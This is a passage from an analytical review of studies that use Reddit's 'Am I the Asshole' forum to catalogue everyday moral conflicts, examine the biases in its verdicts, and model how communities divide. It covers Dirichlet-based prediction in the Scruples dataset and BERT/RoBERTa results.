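The table also doesn't show that people mind dishonesty more than harm. Yudkin and colleagues see some support for the theory that people are especially alert to breaches of trust, because these undermine cooperation, but they warn that the worst harms are probably missing from the data. The forum's rules exclude violence and revenge, and someone who has done something plainly terrible has little reason to ask strangers whether it was wrong. If everyone condemns an assault and 35% of people condemn a tactless joke, but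 only the jokes reach the forum, the average for harm will be 35%. Serious lies probably reach the forum more easily, since no rule excludes them and people who lie often believe they had a good excuse. The lies and harms in the table may therefore differ a lot in severity.

Selection may also partly explain the low score for relational omissions. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people worry more than they need to about refusing requests. That may be true, but people who post about a refusal may mostly be those who faced an unreasonable demand, and they are cleared by strangers rather than by the people they let down.

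### Checking the catalogue outside Reddit

To find out whether AITA's conflicts resemble other people's, Yudkin and colleagues recruited a sample matching the US population on basic census characteristics. They asked each person to describe an experience that had made them worry that they were in the wrong. After removing very short answers and some that ChatGPT had written, they had 510 stories. A separate group of 144 people sorted these into the 29 types and rated how wrong each writer had been.

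The types that were common on AITA were also common in the survey, with a correlation of 0.73, though the most common type in the survey was unintended harm rather than relational transgression. The correlation between how harshly people judged each type on AITA and in the survey was 0.68. These results are strong evidence that the catalogue doesn't just reflect the preoccupations of Reddit users. They are weaker evidence about how Americans judge, because only the storytellers were a representative sample, and other people rated their stories.

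Both correlations are calculated across 29 types, not individual cases. They could not show agreement on cases, because the two groups judged different stories. Two communities could read the same posts and each condemn 45% of the cheating and 24% of the relational omissions without ever condemning the same post. Their averages would match perfectly, but a model that learned from one community would be useless for predicting what the other thought of a particular story.

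The earlier study, in which people labelled 5,090 posts, is a better guide to individual cases because the readers also gave their own verdicts. Post by post, these correlated with Reddit's at 0.59, so Reddit's verdicts account for about 35% of the variation in the readers'. Random noise must lower the correlation, since each post had only three or four readers, but the researchers chose equal numbers of posts that Reddit condemned, cleared and disagreed about, which probably raises it. Either way, Reddit's verdict on a post is a useful but quite unreliable predictor of what other people would say.

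### Moral foundations theory

Many psychologists would describe these conflicts with a much shorter list. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain why moral judgements differ between cultures yet have so much in common. It traces them to five kinds of intuition: care (protecting and nurturing others), fairness (equal treatment and reward), loyalty (to one's group), authority (respect for rank and order) and sanctity (keeping the body and sacred things free from contamination). According to the theory, all five are universal, but cultures express and value them differently. The theory has been especially popular for explaining politics. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives relied on all five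 more evenly.

Psychologists disagree about whether there are five moral foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival theory in which nearly all moral judgement is based on perceived harm, and a revision that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Studies often find several dimensions, but people who score high on one tend to score high on others. Another theory, morality as cooperation, has seven domains. *Less Is Moral* (2026) points out that some of these match the foundations, while others, such as duties to kin and respect for property, have no equivalent.

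Yudkin and colleagues compared their 29 types with the moral foundations and found the expected correlations, but they were weak. Distributive fairness correlated with the fairness foundation at 0.29, and allowing harm correlated with the care foundation at 0.17. Misrepresentation, privacy violation, betraying a secret and relational omission correlated with every foundation at less than 0.1. Yudkin and colleagues conclude that the foundations can't account for the variety of everyday moral experience.

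Some of this weakness may come from the measuring tool. They detected foundations with a dictionary that links words to foundations, and such dictionaries are crude. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* reports that about 90% of the words in the dictionary they used appear in neither of the two other common ones. One of those two links "father" to authority and "mother" to care. Nguyen and colleagues used that dictionary on their own posts, and it found no foundation in 43% of the top comments, including the one about the bereaved employee, which plainly appeals to fairness.

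Findings can change with a better tool, such as Mformer, a language model trained on 87,135 labelled texts to recognise the foundations. The dictionary had shown sanctity to be a major concern in top comments on posts about family and marriage, whereas Mformer pointed to loyalty. Results like these cast doubt on the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that combining topics changes which foundations people appeal to, because that claim relied on the dictionary.

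The foundations can still help describe what divides people. In one thread, a narrator having a long Catholic wedding had invited atheist friends only to the party, to spare them the ceremony. Commenters sided against the narrator, 471 to 397. According to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, the odds of a comment appealing to care were about 1.6 times as high among the narrator's defenders, and the odds of it appealing to fairness were 2.5 times as high among the critics. An assistant could use this to explain that the friends may feel excluded by a gesture meant kindly.

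But better detection wouldn't fix the gap that Yudkin and colleagues identify in the theory itself. The five foundations don't include honesty or what people owe each other because of their relationship. Loyalty sounds close to these obligations, but it doesn't fit many of the cases. One narrator had taken other people's clothes out of the washing machine and not hung them up. Another expected his girlfriend to remove the lint from his jacket. These conflicts are about what housemates or partners can reasonably expect of each other, not about betraying a group.

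### Who the parties are to each other

Questions like these dominate the forum. Yudkin and colleagues searched for phrases such as "my sister" and "my neighbor", and found one of 41 common relationships in just over 80% of posts, though a post that mentions a sister may be about a quarrel with someone else. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, had a language model sort 36,163 posts by the kind of relationship involved. Family, romance and friendship accounted for 91%, work and school for 5%, and strangers for 4%. They used only posts whose narrators gave their age and gender. Narrators may do this more often in stories about partners and relatives, so the figure for strangers could be too low.

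The type of conflict varies with the relationship. In Yudkin and colleagues' data, posts that mention a mother are more likely to be about failing to do what someone expected, while posts that mention a boyfriend are more likely to be about expecting something of someone else. Unmet expectations are more common between people who are close, and queue-jumping, breaches of public norms and reporting someone to the authorities are more common between people who aren't.

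People do different things to their mothers and their managers, so none of this proves that the relationship itself changes the verdict. Testing that requires an experiment that keeps the act the same. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 454 people in China eight stories in which someone wronged them. In one, they had done 80% of a job but received only half the pay. The wrongdoer was a parent for some participants and a superior, a colleague or a salesperson for others. Participants judged the same acts least harshly from a parent and most harshly from a salesperson, with a difference of between 0.3 and 1 point on a seven-point scale. In a later experiment, Chinese participants were stricter than Americans about superiors, colleagues and salespeople, but less strict about parents.

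Standard test scenarios leave out most information about how the people involved know each other. The people on a trolley track are usually strangers to whoever pulls the lever, and many laboratory stories don't specify any relationship, so that nothing distracts from the act. An agent that helps with correspondence needs this information for almost every message. Before predicting how people will react, it should check earlier correspondence or ask to find out who the message is for.

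The catalogue can also help the agent compare ways of cancelling. Skipping the wedding is a relational omission and perhaps a broken promise, and inventing an illness adds a misrepresentation. People on AITA condemn misrepresentation nearly twice as often as relational omission, which gives the agent some reason, though a weak one, to suggest leaving out the lie. These rates are averages over very different stories, so to predict how people would judge this lie, the agent would have to consider the rest of the story.

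## How forum data misrepresents people's moral views

Anyone who uses AITA to predict what people will think has to assume that its verdicts resemble other people's, but the verdicts may differ for reasons that range from the age of the commenters to the honesty of the narrators. Researchers have measured some of these problems much better than others.

### Who does the judging

The forum's users are young. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure of 44% aged 18 to 29 for Reddit as a whole. On AITA itself, people aged 19 to 26 wrote nearly half of the posts that Betti and colleagues collected, and women wrote 65% of them. Hou and colleagues used introductions such as "F29" to work out the gender and birth year of 105,376 users. Of these, 69% were women, and the median birth year was 1998. (The method matters. *Morality in the mundane* arrived at 90% women after keeping only posts with a very popular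 comment from an established commenter.)

These figures describe narrators, but a model learns from the people who judge them. About 70% of the 2.4 million users in Hou and colleagues' data only ever commented, so they never introduced themselves in a post. Women wrote 81% of the comments whose writers the researchers could identify, but these writers had all posted stories of their own, which may make them unusual. Upvotes don't show who cast them.

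Hou and colleagues analysed 126,716 comments, allowing for the topic of the post and for some commenters being harsher than others. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points in quarrels between a man and a woman, and undetectable in quarrels between two people of the same gender. So commenters seem to be taking sides, not going easy on their own gender in general. Age mattered less. A 20-year-old was about one point more likely to clear another 20-year-old than a 30-year-old, and the effect faded among older commenters.

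Researchers can correct for this kind of imbalance by weighting each group according to its share of the population:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $p_g$ is the share of its commenters who clear the narrator. Suppose 74% of women and 66% of men would clear a narrator. If women write 81% of the comments, 72.5% of the comments will favour the narrator, and correcting for an even balance of men and women lowers that to 70%. Real corrections would often be smaller. On Hou and colleagues' estimates, a woman quarrelling with a man would lose about 1.7 points of support if half the commenters were men.

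The assumption that a 50-year-old on AITA judges like other 50-year-olds is questionable, because people who choose to judge strangers' quarrels may differ from their peers in ways that nobody has recorded. *Morality in the mundane* found, for example, that commenters mainly active in Reddit's art and music communities expressed worry and concern more often than those who preferred news and politics.

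Hiring new people to judge forum posts helps only if they represent the public better than the forum's users do. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 undergraduates to label moral concerns in comments from AITA and 11 other communities. Five of them, chosen partly for their consistency, did most of the labelling. The annotators were more liberal than the average American and came from richer families.

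Weighting also can't supply the views of people who are absent. AITA is in English, and Yudkin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States. They suggest that collectivist societies may put more emphasis on harmony and on duties to parents. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) compares answers from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its dataset, UniMoral, includes 200 dilemmas from AITA and similar Reddit communities, and others that a language model generated from psychologists' tests of moral reasoning. The model also rewrote each Reddit post as a choice between two actions. A translation program put everything into the other five languages, and people checked the results. Three crowd workers per language then said what they would do in each case and, for some dilemmas, explained why.

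Speakers of all six languages cared about acting with good character, but their other priorities differed. Russian speakers put more weight on following rules, Spanish speakers on the good of the majority, Hindi and Arabic speakers on sacred values, and Chinese speakers on politeness.

These are useful hints, but three people can't show how opinion divides among speakers of a language, and Arabic speakers on a crowd-work website don't represent Arabic speakers in general. Because the dilemmas started out in English, UniMoral can show how Arabic speakers respond to problems that English speakers post on Reddit, but not which problems trouble Arabic speakers in their own lives. To predict how a family in Cairo would react to a late cancellation, researchers would have to collect disputes from people who live there.

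### Which conflicts reach the forum

Violent and obvious cases rarely reach the forum, so a model trained on AITA learns from few serious wrongs and might rate one as an ordinary quarrel. Giving some posts more weight can't supply the missing cases. Yudkin and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample, but they asked for experiences that had made people worry they were in the wrong, so the survey doesn't supply these cases either. Researchers have to write the obvious cases themselves or find them elsewhere.

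The way researchers select posts affects even the overall rate of blame. The narrator was judged at fault in 22% of Betti and colleagues' posts but in 40% of those in Zhou, Smith and Lee's *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (2021). Betti and colleagues kept only posts whose narrators gave their age and gender. Zhou and colleagues required at least 20 comments and dropped every post where the verdict was that everyone or no one was wrong. A program that assigned blame at the base rate, regardless of the story, would blame narrators nearly twice as often if it learned that rate from Zhou and colleagues' posts.

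Differences in what people post can also look like prejudice among commenters. Betti and colleagues found that the odds of being judged at fault were 2.2 times as high for men as for women. Commenters might be biased against men, or men might post about worse behaviour. When they matched men's stories with similar ones by women, the ratio fell to 1.5. They then had people check a sample of the matches. Men were condemned 30 percentage points more often in pairs where the stories turned out to differ, but only 3 points more often where the stories really were similar, a gap that could easily be chance.

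Most of the original difference therefore seems to come from what men post. The paper's title, *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, is stronger than this evidence supports, because the confidence interval for the similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them. Hou and colleagues' results suggest a small bias, which the matched pairs could not have detected. Women receive about 82% of their comments from their own gender and men only 20%, which at 3.2 points per same-gender comment would put men at a disadvantage of about 2 points.

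A model trained on the raw posts could still learn that men are usually guilty and judge a man more harshly than a woman even when his story is no worse than hers. One precaution is to swap words such as "wife" and "husband" at random during training, as Betti and colleagues did with the program that helped match their stories.

Another problem is that the forum's question, "Am I the asshole?", is about a person's character, whereas ethicists often ask whether an act was wrong. Someone who is owed money has a right to ask for it back, but asking at the debtor's father's funeral would probably get a verdict of YTA. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked the judges in their survey whether each writer was "in the wrong", and the types of conflict came out in a similar order. This suggests that the wording has little effect on how types of conflict compare on average, but the two questions could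 still get different answers in a case like the funeral.

*Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) gives some reason to expect a difference. Negative character traits in AITA stories, such as being controlling, drew commenters' attention and were associated with more blame, while traits that evoked sympathy were associated with less. Researchers can fix this problem fairly easily, at least for new data, by asking the same judges both questions about the same posts.

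### One side of the story

Readers can react only to what the narrator has chosen to mention, and the narrator also decides how to phrase it.

Zhou and colleagues looked at phrasing in 22,795 posts. Laboratory research had suggested that victims seem more responsible for what happened to them when they are the subject of a passive sentence. If that holds on AITA, "I was removed from the bridal party" should attract more blame than "She removed me from the bridal party". Zhou and colleagues therefore expected to find more passives about the narrator in posts with a YTA verdict. They found the opposite. The narrator was the subject of 45.8% of the passives in NTA posts and 37.4% of those in YTA posts. (*Morality in the mundane* cites the paper for the reverse, that such passives go with a negative judgement.)

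They also tested the idea that people escape blame by presenting themselves as victims. A program marked who did each action (the agent) and who it was done to (the patient). This time the results went in the expected direction, but only slightly. Narrators were 50.2% of the agents in YTA posts and 48.2% in NTA posts. They were 23.2% of the patients in YTA posts and 23.8% in NTA posts. These differences are statistically significant only because the dataset is so large. Adding agent and patient counts to a simple model that predicted verdicts from post length improved its F1 score by about one percentage point.

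None of this shows that phrasing changes verdicts. People who were thrown out of a bridal party are more likely to write that they were removed from one, and they may get sympathy because of what happened, however they phrase it. Zhou and colleagues also note that narrators might adjust their wording to look less guilty, or write differently because they feel guilty. They still conclude that the way a situation is described "does appear to influence how blame is assigned", which a correlation alone can't show. A proper test would change only the wording of a post and randomly assign readers to each version, as researchers have already done with language models.

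Omitted facts are probably a bigger problem than phrasing. Suppose a narrator complains that a friend was cold to her after she cancelled on the wedding, but leaves out that the friend had paid for the narrator's flight. A neutral rewrite, like the ones in UniMoral, would remove the self-pity but couldn't supply the missing fact. More judges wouldn't help, since they would all read the same account.

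### Votes that follow other votes

Commenters and voters on AITA can see what others have decided. Comments that win votes early become more visible, so more people read them and vote for them. Botzer and colleagues warn that Reddit votes are "susceptible to path dependency effects", meaning that chance differences in early voting can change the final result. Chen and colleagues did not use votes to measure how certain each side was, because votes tend to favour the majority or the official verdict.

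If the flair comes from the single top comment, as Nguyen and colleagues report, one lucky early comment can determine it. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) instead describes the flair as the tag with the most upvotes across all comments, which would reduce the influence of any one comment.

Chen and colleagues tested how people respond to other people's verdicts. They gave 2,159 participants two AITA dilemmas each and asked twice for a verdict and a confidence rating. In between, some participants saw what percentage of AITA commenters had disagreed with them, without any arguments, while a control group did an unrelated task. In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant switched sides or became less confident. Among participants who saw the percentages, 15.9%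 of judgements weakened. The effect was mostly among people who learned that they were in the minority. Their judgements weakened 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Many others became more confident.

The same tendencies would exaggerate consensus in a live thread. The effect might even be stronger there because forum users, unlike the participants, often see other people's verdicts before committing to their own. But forum users also see arguments, which may be good reasons to change their minds.

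Goglia and colleagues found that verdicts moved away from a thread's flair after it appeared at 18 hours, which seems to be the opposite of following the crowd. They compared comments from before and after the flair in 4,695 threads with about four million comments. Later commenters mostly agreed with the flair on whether the narrator was at fault but differed on the exact tag, for example by answering NAH under an NTA flair. They also gave fewer verdicts and used more persuasive language.

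These results are compatible because they concern different people. Chen and colleagues observed the same people before and after they saw the majority view. In Goglia and colleagues' threads, only 1% of users gave a new verdict after the flair appeared, so nearly all the later verdicts came from newcomers who had chosen to join a discussion that was already settled. People who agree with a verdict have little reason to repeat it a day later. So votes probably overstate agreement, and late comments may overstate dissent. Researchers who merge NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH will remove much of the distortion in late comments.

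Counting commenters instead of votes barely changes which posts are judged most harshly. But the rankings could match even if voting turned every 70% majority into a 90% one, and that difference matters a great deal to an assistant that needs to know how divided people are. Both methods also count opinions that are not independent of one another.

The best remedy is to ask people who haven't seen any other answers. Chen and colleagues did this in the first step of their experiment and got about 32 independent verdicts on each of 135 dilemmas. They paid £1.95 per participant, or just under £1 per verdict. At that rate, 32 verdicts on each of 100,000 posts would cost about £3 million. Most researchers could afford this only for a sample of posts, which they could use to estimate how far off the forum's tallies are.

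Votes may also affect what people post. Botzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that users of Facebook and Twitter are more likely to share headlines that provoke moral outrage, which the sites' algorithms then spread further. In their own study of ten other Reddit communities, mostly for advice and confessions, posts whose narrators were judged favourably got higher scores by contrast, but many of these posts were about somebody wronging the narrator, and the replies combined sympathy for the narrator with outrage at the other party.

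Narrators who want upvotes therefore have a reason to portray someone else as being in the wrong. Botzer and colleagues argue that favourable judgements must cause the higher scores, because the post comes before the votes. That doesn't follow, since a well-written post might attract both favourable judgements and upvotes.

### Invented and machine-written posts

Some forum stories may be made up. Narrators are anonymous and readers have no obvious way to tell a true story from a plausible fake, so nobody has a good estimate of how many are invented. *Morality in the mundane* left out deleted posts partly because they might include fake stories meant to provoke outrage.

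Machine-written text is easier to study, although estimates of its prevalence vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applied a statistical detector to text posted in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. By its deliberately conservative estimate, machine-generated text made up a marginal share overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months. This text got about as much engagement as human writing. ReddVisible's *AI is Burning Mods Out* reports one moderator's estimate that up to 50% of submissions now involve AI, despite AITA's ban on it. Stan Ventures reports a similar figure from moderators in 2025, which includes posts "enhanced" with tools such as Grammarly. Those posts may tell true stories, so the figure doesn't measure how many posts are fake.

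For comparison, Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a random sample of English-language web pages in June 2026. Moderators regard the problem on Reddit as serious. *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* (Boran, 2026) describes a Cornell study in which 15 of them were interviewed and complained of declining quality and disrupted communities.

Detectors are better at estimating how many posts are machine-written than at identifying which ones, because they sometimes misclassify individual texts, as Pew Research Center notes. Suppose 9% of posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of human posts. More than a third of the posts it flags will be human. A researcher who deletes every flagged post will lose many genuine quarrels, perhaps disproportionately from people who write formally.

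An invented post can still be useful if the people judging it are real, because their verdicts show how they judge such a story, just as responses to a vignette would. But invented posts distort the picture of which conflicts people have, and they may contain more obvious villains than real life does. Machine-written comments are worse, because the verdicts themselves aren't people's opinions.

The simplest protection against AI-written posts is to use old data. The posts in Scruples date from 2018 and 2019, and Yudkin and colleagues' collection ends in July 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But a model trained on this data will miss any later change in norms.

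### Consent, deletion and access

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users "have not consented to research studies", and they release only anonymous, aggregated data. Botzer and colleagues treated their work as research on human subjects and obtained approval from their university's review board, as did Yudkin and colleagues. A review board can approve a study without the consent of the people in it. The narrators at least chose to post in public, but the people they describe, such as mothers-in-law and flatmates, had no say and may not know that the posts exist.

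Researchers differ in what they share. Yudkin and colleagues' dataset includes identifiers that link each entry to the live Reddit post, which lets others check and extend the work but also makes the narrator's account easy to find. Lourie and colleagues used the bot's copies of the original posts, so their dataset can preserve details that a narrator later edited out.

Respecting deletions can also introduce error. *Morality in the mundane* excluded deleted posts and anything from deleted accounts. If narrators are more likely to delete a post after a harsh verdict, the remaining posts will make the forum's verdicts look more lenient than they were. For example, if 30% of narrators are judged at fault and a third of them delete their posts, while everyone else's stay up, the rate among the remaining posts will be 22%. A researcher could avoid this by using an archive that captured the posts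 early, but that would mean keeping posts people had tried to withdraw.

The data also depend on what researchers can obtain. Hou and colleagues' comments end in 2022 because those were the ones they could find online. Like most researchers in this field, they relied on the Pushshift archive, which Yudkin and colleagues describe as complying with Reddit's terms of service. Even if an archive complies with the terms for research, a company must establish separately that it may train a commercial assistant on the posts.

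### Which errors researchers can correct

Some of these errors concern the judges and others the stories, and the judges are much easier to replace. From the easiest to correct to the hardest, the main ones are:

| Error | What would correct it |
|---|---|
| Too many women and young people among the commenters | Weighting, where their age and gender are known |
| Verdicts influenced by earlier verdicts | New judges who answer alone |
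| A question about character instead of the act | New judges who answer both questions |
| Machine-written posts and comments | Data from before late 2022, which is becoming dated |
| Missing countries and languages | New conflicts and new judges from each place |
| Missing serious and obvious cases | New cases from outside the forum |
| Accounts from only one party | The other party's account |

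The imbalance of age and gender gets the most attention, but the measured effects of sharing the narrator's gender or age amount to only a few percentage points. That would rarely change a verdict except in a close case. Herding is probably more serious for a model that predicts how opinion divides, and less so for one that predicts only which side wins. (Whether the winning side is right is a separate question, which no sample of opinions can answer.)

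One-sided narration is the hardest problem to correct because neither weighting the data nor recruiting new judges can recover a fact the narrator left out. Researchers would have to find the other party to each quarrel and ask for their version, which anonymity makes nearly impossible on Reddit. They could do this with couples or flatmates who agreed to take part, though on a far smaller scale.

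Like AITA's readers, an assistant that gives advice hears only one side, so in that respect the forum is realistic training data. A model could learn from it quite well how strangers would react to the user's account. But the other people involved, such as a friend whose wedding the dispute is about, will judge by what actually happened, including what the user left out, and the forum has no record of how people in their position responded.

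## Predicting how a community will divide

One AITA narrator asked whether it was wrong to keep quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven people blamed the narrator and eight didn't. Scruples Anecdotes gives this story the same label as the one about the salesperson, where the vote was seven to nothing, though one changed vote would have reversed it. A model trained on such labels learns to give both stories the same answer, and an assistant that relies on it will reassure a user who should expect half their friends to be angry.

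Lourie and colleagues instead had their models predict the judgement distribution, which is the share of people giving each verdict. They scored the predictions with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what people actually answered. If $Y_j$ of $N$ voters chose verdict $j$ and the model gave that verdict probability $p_j$, the score for one story is

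$$-\sum_j \frac{Y_j}{N} \ln p_j$$

and lower is better. On the cheating story, a model that gave the two verdicts 50% each would score 0.69. A model that was 95% sure of the winning verdict would score 1.43, about twice as bad, although a test that checked only the label would mark it correct.

### Two meanings of 50%

Even a predicted share can be ambiguous. Most neural networks that choose between options compute a score for each option and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step called a softmax. Lourie and colleagues point out that a softmax output of 50% could mean that everyone will agree about the story but the model can't predict which way, or that the model predicts with confidence that people will split evenly.

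If the model can't interpret the story, an assistant should ask the user for more detail or look for a better source of advice. If the community really is split, more detail may not help, and the assistant should tell the user to expect some objections whatever they do.

Lourie and colleagues separate the two meanings by changing the network's last step. For a verdict $j$ with score $z_j$, the network outputs $\alpha_j = e^{z_j}$, the positive number a softmax would compute before dividing to make the outputs add up to 1. The alphas define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the ways the votes might divide. If $A$ is the sum of the alphas, the average predicted share for verdict $j$ is $\alpha_j/A$, which equals the softmax probability. The softmax discards $A$ itself, which determines how tightly the distribution clusters around its average, with a larger $A$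 giving a tighter cluster.

When there are only two verdicts, alphas of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split on average. With (1, 1), the share of the community that gives the first verdict is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With (50, 50), that share has a 95% chance of being between about 40% and 60%.

The votes on a thread are a sample from these shares, and the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution gives the probability of any particular count:

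$$P(Y \mid \alpha) = \frac{N!\;\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N+A)} \prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_j+\alpha_j)}{Y_j!\;\Gamma(\alpha_j)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. (Lourie and colleagues print $\Gamma(N)$ and $\Gamma(Y_j)$ where the standard formula has $N!$ and $Y_j!$. These terms depend only on the votes, which training can't change, so the fit is the same.)

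The formula is easier to understand one vote at a time. The first voter picks verdict $j$ with probability $\alpha_j/A$. That vote adds 1 to the verdict's alpha, the second voter picks using the new numbers, and so on. If the alphas start at (1, 1), the probability that ten voters all choose the first verdict is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. If they start at (50, 50), it is 50/100 × 51/101 × … × 59/109, or about 0.0015, because each vote barely changes the next voter's probabilities.

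| Alphas | Average prediction | Probability of a 5–5 vote | Probability of a 10–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% each | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| (50, 50) | 50% each | 0.235 | 0.0015 |

During training, the network adjusts its scores to make the actual votes as probable as possible, and its loss for each thread is the negative logarithm of that probability. If half of a set of threads that the network can't distinguish end 10–0 and the other half end 0–10, alphas of (1, 1) give a loss of 2.4 per thread and (50, 50) give 6.5, so the network learns to keep the alphas small. If all the threads end 5–5, (50, 50) give a loss of only 1.4, and the network learns to make the alphas large. The network couldn't learn this difference from ordinary cross-entropy, because a flat prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every one of these threads.

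This method is elegant, but the alphas may not measure what Lourie and colleagues want. When early comments influence later ones, similar stories can end up with very different votes by luck. Training will then shrink the alphas, so small alphas may mean that the thread was unpredictable rather than that the model failed to follow the story. Lourie and colleagues show the predicted distributions for two examples, but they don't report whether the model makes larger errors where its alphas are small. Their main score can't show this either, because it uses only the average prediction.

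### The highest score any model could reach

A perfect prediction for the cheating story would still have a cross-entropy of 0.69. To judge a model, researchers therefore need to know the best possible score on a given set of votes. Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows exactly how the whole community would divide on each story, but not which members happened to vote. They call their estimate of the oracle's score BEST, for "Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus".

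They first fit a single Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the stories, to describe how opinion usually divides. Then they add each story's votes to that distribution's alphas, which gives a range of plausible shares for that story. If the general alphas were (1, 1), for example, the seven unanimous votes on the salesperson would give (8, 1), and the best guess would be that 89% of the community agreed, not 100%. Finally, they draw a set of shares for each story from its range, score the draws as if they were the oracle's predictions, and average the scores over several thousand repetitions.

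The oracle falls short of a perfect score even when it only has to predict the winning verdict. It always predicts the verdict most of the community holds, but a small group of voters will sometimes favour the minority's verdict by chance. The ceiling therefore depends on the dataset and would rise with more votes per story.

One person does much worse than the oracle because people answer with their own verdict. On a story that divides the community 60 to 40, two people in five hold the minority view, and they score as if they had made a mistake when they haven't. Asking each person to estimate everyone else's votes would be fairer, but Lourie and colleagues consider it difficult to get such predictions from people, so they recommend the ceiling as a target instead of human performance.

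The estimate rests on three assumptions: people vote independently, the true shares roughly follow a Dirichlet distribution, and the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. In simulations of the Anecdotes, the estimated cross-entropy was within 0.1% of the oracle's true score, and within 0.4% when the researchers broke the second assumption. They did not simulate voters who copy each other. On AITA, where commenters can read earlier verdicts, copying probably makes the ceiling too optimistic. The calculation counts every lopsided thread as evidence of a lopsided community, even if the first few comments swayed the rest, and no model could predict the direction of that influence from the story alone.

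### How the Scruples models did

Lourie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models that were strong at the time but are now long outdated, so the results are mainly of historical interest. F1 in this table is an average across verdicts that gives rare ones, such as INFO, the same weight as common ones. Always answering OTHER would have been right on about two-thirds of the Anecdotes, but its F1 is only 0.161.

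| | Anecdotes: F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the text | 0.161 | 1.609 | 0.342 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa trained on winning verdicts | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet output | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The best model came close to human performance on the Dilemmas, where the task is to pick the less ethical of two short actions. It did worse on the Anecdotes, where it scored closer to a program that ignores the story than to a person.

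The cross-entropy of 1.030 looks better than it is because the 1.609 in the first row, the score for giving all five verdicts the same probability, is very easy to beat. A program that ignored the story and always predicted the forum's overall shares (54% OTHER, 30% AUTHOR and so on) would score about 1.13. The model got only about a quarter of the way from that score to the ceiling. On the Dilemmas, where an even split is the natural guess, it got about two-thirds of the way from an even split to the ceiling.

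The Dirichlet output also matters less than the table suggests. In a separate comparison on the development set, Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa in several ways. Training it with an ordinary softmax on each story's vote shares gave a cross-entropy of 1.027 on the Anecdotes, the same as the Dirichlet version, and a higher F1 (0.346 against 0.296). Both did slightly better than training on the winning verdict, which gave 1.043. Treating each vote as a separate example gave 1.045, probably because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training. So the benefit came from using all the votes without letting the stories with the most votes dominate. The Dirichlet version can also express uncertainty about the shares, a potential advantage that this comparison doesn't measure.

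### Were the long stories the obstacle?

Lourie and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tasks as a sign that their models had learned basic ethical judgements but couldn't follow complicated stories. This is plausible, because the short actions come from the titles of the same posts and the same kind of model did well on them. A much simpler program that only counts words and phrases reached an F1 of 0.643 on the Dilemmas but 0.192 on the Anecdotes, barely better than ignoring the text. Single words carry much of the meaning of a short phrase, but in a long post a word such as "lying" might describe the narrator or the other party, or might just mean lying down.

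But the tasks differ in other ways too. The Dilemmas ask which of two unrelated actions is worse, while the Anecdotes ask how to divide blame between people who have wronged each other. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second, even when the story is only two sentences long. The Anecdotes also have five possible verdicts. Some are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from, and the ceiling accounts for disagreement among voters but not for this shortage.

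Length may also have caused trouble because the models didn't receive the whole story, rather than because they failed to understand it. They could process at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the average anecdote is about 411 words and punctuation marks long. Many stories must have exceeded the limit and had their endings cut off.

Some short stories are hard as well. In one, the narrator has designed a gym routine of 30 to 45 minutes around a single type of machine. The gym has five of these machines and is sometimes busy. Five of the nine voters blamed the narrator, and two wanted more information. The story is hard because it never mentions other people waiting, so readers have to infer that someone probably will be. Inferring an unstated consequence is part of what Lourie and colleagues mean by understanding a narrative, but it has little to do with length.

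One could test their explanation by comparing the model's errors on short and long anecdotes, or by giving it accurate summaries of the long ones, but they report neither test. The results show that a model's success on the Dilemmas poorly predicts how well it will handle a real quarrel.

### Predicting a verdict and reading one

Other researchers have predicted a single verdict for each post, with mixed success. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* trained BERT on 97,000 posts to predict whether the verdict would go against the narrator. The model was right 62% of the time, but about 75% of the verdicts favoured the narrator, so always predicting that outcome would have been more accurate.

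That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because its training gave extra weight to the rarer verdict, which lowers accuracy on the common one. On a test set with equal numbers of each verdict, the model was again right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned only a little. When it predicted a verdict against the narrator, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for posts picked at random.

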